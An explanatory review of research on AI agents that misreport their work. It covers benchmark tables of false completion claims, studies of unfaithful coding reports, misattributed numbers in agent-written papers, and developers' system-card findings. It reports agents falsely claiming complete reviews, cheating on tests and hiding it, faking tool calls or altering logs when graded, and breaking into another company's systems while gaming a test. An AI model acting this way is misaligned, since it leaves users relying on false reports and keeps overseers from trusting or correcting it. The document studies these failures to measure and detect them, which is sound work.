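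The test for whether an agent had read a file was very lenient. A file counted as read if the agent saw at least one line from it that appeared in no other file, whether by opening the file or through a search. Lines seen by subagents, helper agents that some agents give part of their work to, also counted.

If an agent missed at least one file, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the agent's final report and a record of which files the agent had read. The model judged whether the report explicitly claimed a complete review, left the gap unmentioned or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each of these runs eight times, and 91% of the runs got the same verdict every time. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made an explicit false claim or only left out the gap. These repeats show how consistent the model's verdicts were, but not whether people would agree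 with them.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the unread files in 213 and admitted leaving files unread in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the runs with unread files. The last three columns of the table show percentages of these same runs.

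| Model | Runs with unread files | Explicit false claim | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
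| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Grok made the fewest explicit false claims but left the gap unmentioned in two-thirds of its incomplete runs, so it helps to keep the two kinds of misleading report separate. A report can leave a gap unmentioned and still contain only true statements. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never opened 85 of them. Skipping some files can also be a sensible way to do a review. The 52.8% of incomplete runs with an explicit false claim is therefore the firmer measure of overclaiming, while the 80.4% better indicates how often a user would be unaware of the gap.

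Some of the false claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it, so most of the agents that made false claims hadn't just overlooked a few files. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest report in another run on the proofs, saying that it had read 74 of them line by line and describing 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

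The lenient test also misses some false claims. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported having read all 240 proofs when it had seen at least part of every file but only 57% of the lines. The benchmark counted that review as complete. Of the runs counted as complete, 18% covered less than half of the lines.

A user who sees only the report can't tell whether its claim of a complete review is true. On these tasks, 409 runs made that claim falsely and at most 366 could have made it truthfully, so most such claims were false. But the researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they found that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore describe long, demanding reviews rather than agents' work in general.

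### What the unread files contained

Agents that explicitly overstated how much they had read missed 58% of the planted defects, and agents that didn't mention what they had left unread missed 42%. Agents that had seen something from every file missed 32%. Unread material, rather than the false statement, caused the higher miss rates. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't.

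Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of the defects, 77%. Many of these runs came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot, so comparisons that pool all five tasks are rough. More importantly, a reader of an honest report knows that someone still has to check the rest of the work.

An agent can open a file without checking it properly. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off the proof. When the model approved the proof, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had recognised a familiar argument and stopped reading closely. It also said it had checked the proof line by line. A log can show that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, but it can seldom show that the agent read a file carelessly.

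### Does delegating the reading help?

Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the Claude and GPT models. They required the agents to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited subagents in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with unread files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Explicit false claims, as a share of those runs | 61% | 50% |
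| Unmentioned gaps, as a share of those runs | 20% | 44% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |

Requiring agents to use subagents made a misleading report less likely overall, because more reviews were complete. But when files remained unread, the agents reported this in only 6% of runs, down from 19% without the requirement.

This increase doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest. The runs left incomplete with subagents may differ from those left incomplete without them, for instance because fewer files are missing and the gap is easier to overlook. The whole increase also came from gaps that agents didn't mention, while explicit false claims became less common, as one would expect if the main agent often didn't know which files its subagents had skipped.

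### Reports from real coding sessions

Ordinary coding sessions give a better idea of how common false reports are in practice than tests designed to tempt an agent into overclaiming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used logs from developers who had agreed to share their sessions publicly. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports that met the study's criteria, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

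A claim about the work or its results is "unfaithful" if the log contradicts it or doesn't support it. The term therefore covers much more than overclaiming, and an untested explanation of a bug would count. A long report also has more chances to contain an unfaithful claim. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and the detector's published accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

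The researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims to see what kinds agents get wrong. In each case, the agent had admitted or corrected the problem after a user challenged its report. Some claims belonged to more than one category.

| What was wrong with the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| It overstated what the work had achieved | 69% |
| It misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check | 13% |
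| It gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 12% |
| It credited work or information to the wrong file, version or source | 8% |

These shares depend on what users notice. Users can easily tell when software still doesn't work, but they may never complain about a wrong explanation of why it broke. Overstated success therefore probably makes up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of the ones users notice.

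Many of the overstatements are closer to overconfidence than to overclaiming. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung on the next attempt. The agent had run the test but concluded too much from it. Another agent overclaimed by listing a chart button among seven places where it had added a tooltip. For the button, it had only imported the tooltip code. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported a particular action in this way, but in another 110 the agent said that something was complete or correct when part of it was not.

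Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further turns from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

Yang and colleagues took their challenged cases from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed episodes the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

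Agents had misreported the state of their work in 22.6% of these episodes. The data don't include false reports that no developer challenged, so the study can't show what share of all sessions had a false report. Unchallenged reports may do the most harm, because developers go on to rely on them.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes over time, but the number of episodes per user turn was falling, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The growth wasn't statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Misreporting made up 27% of command-line episodes and 20% of editor episodes, and command-line sessions made up more of the later data, so the changing mix could account for some of the trend.

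### When the work exists but the report misplaces it

A report can disagree with the records even when the work was done. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, audited an agent that announces repairs to a shared online platform. Of its 179 announcements, ten reported a specific change to the code. They checked all ten, and four failed a test of whether the change was where the agent had said it was.

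However, two of those four changes were in a different file, and another was in a folder that the search hadn't covered. The authors couldn't reproduce the fourth failure. The audit therefore found unreliable reports of where changes were made, but no clear case of an invented repair. Another of its tests required the file's last modification to come after the announcement, so an agent that made a repair and then announced it would fail. The authors run the agent themselves, and ten claims from one system can't establish a general rate.

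Research agents also misreport numbers in the papers they write. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The judge found overclaims in some papers, such as one that reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. It seldom found outright cheating, such as results written directly into the code.

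Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 211 that were actual results, 158 matched the right record and 53 did not. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. One paper gave a standard deviation as an average error, and another presented 1.57, the duration in seconds of a computing step, as a measure of extra computation. The other six numbers were not in the files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. They had deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so 53 out of 211 should not be read as the overall error rate.

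Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correct. But most of the numbers it didn't approve were correct too, so failing to find a matching record is weak evidence that a claim is false.

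Language models can do some of this checking, but they make mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87% of the unfaithful claims in coding reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when given only a one-sentence request to look for such claims. The researchers acknowledge that their detector and its test labels may share some errors.

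### What developers and evaluators publish

AI developers now test for false completion claims themselves, but their figures are hard to compare. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 made explicit false claims in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

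The same card describes problems in Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the card draws on 886 internal sessions and identifies six recurring kinds of failure. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it expects little harm. False completion claims can evidently become less common while lying on request becomes more common, so a benchmark such as MASK can't replace comparing agents' reports with the logs.

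OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly by simulating its use on real coding tasks from the company's employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, including by lying to users, but that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was only about 0.25% of tasks. Yang and colleagues' 37% is about 150 times as high. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts. Yang and colleagues count a progress report with a wrong total as unfaithful, but few people would call that misaligned behaviour.

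Simulated use may be a better guide to ordinary behaviour than tests that tempt a model to be dishonest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test itself when given impossible coding tasks designed to measure honesty, but very rarely did so in the simulations. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may report its failures more candidly than it would in ordinary use.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has mostly published on cheating. Cheating overlaps with overclaiming, but an agent that exploits a bug to pass a test and says so has cheated without overclaiming. The Decoder reports that METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly available model it had tested, and that the model also tried to hide it. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated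 the cheating. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's risk report for February and March 2026, in which METR documented agents that fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found more cheating on the hardest tasks.

### Causes that a log cannot separate

A log can show that a report is false without showing why the agent wrote it. The agent may have lost track of its work. Early parts of a long run can drop out of the context window, and the agent may then assume that it opened files it never reached. This could explain a claim to have read 221 files after opening 175, but it could hardly explain a claim to have read 240 after opening one. Tang and colleagues attributed about 4% of all their episodes to lost context. In about half of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, they couldn't determine the cause.

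An agent may also repeat a subagent's false report in good faith. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the software logs each subagent separately, a researcher can use the logs to find out which agent made the false statement first, but not whether the main agent doubted it.

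Another possible cause is a habit of summarizing. Reviews often begin with a sentence about everything the reviewer read, and a model may write that sentence without checking its record of the run. This fits the finding that agents claimed a complete review about as often after reading very little as after reading nearly everything. If they had been slightly misjudging how much they had read, false claims should have been more common when few files were missing.

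Training may reward this habit. Reward models tend to favour answers without hedges, and graders who see only the final report may prefer one that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap, whether or not the agent did the work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The effect of this training is unclear, because there is no version without it to compare, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting that one skipped part of a tedious task.

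Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming could arise even if graders never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always finished them, its reports of completion would all have been true. The model might then have learned only to report completion, and would keep doing so when the work became long or dull and it left some unfinished.

Experiments could separate some of these causes. Researchers could show the agent a list of the files it had opened just before it wrote its report. If it still claimed a complete review, lost context wouldn't be the explanation. They could also ask the agent separately for the probability that it had opened every file. An agent that answered 30% and then reported reading everything would be contradicting its own estimate, while one that had skipped files but answered 99% might have misremembered. Because the log records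 exactly which files the agent opened, researchers could also use these estimates to measure its calibration.

One way to test whether an agent overclaims strategically, to win approval, is to tell it that its reader will see the log. A strategic agent should then overclaim less, but it might try to change the log instead. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues report that agents that expected a grader to read their logs experimented with altering them, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. For a fair comparison with an agent's report, the log has to come from software that the agent can't write to.
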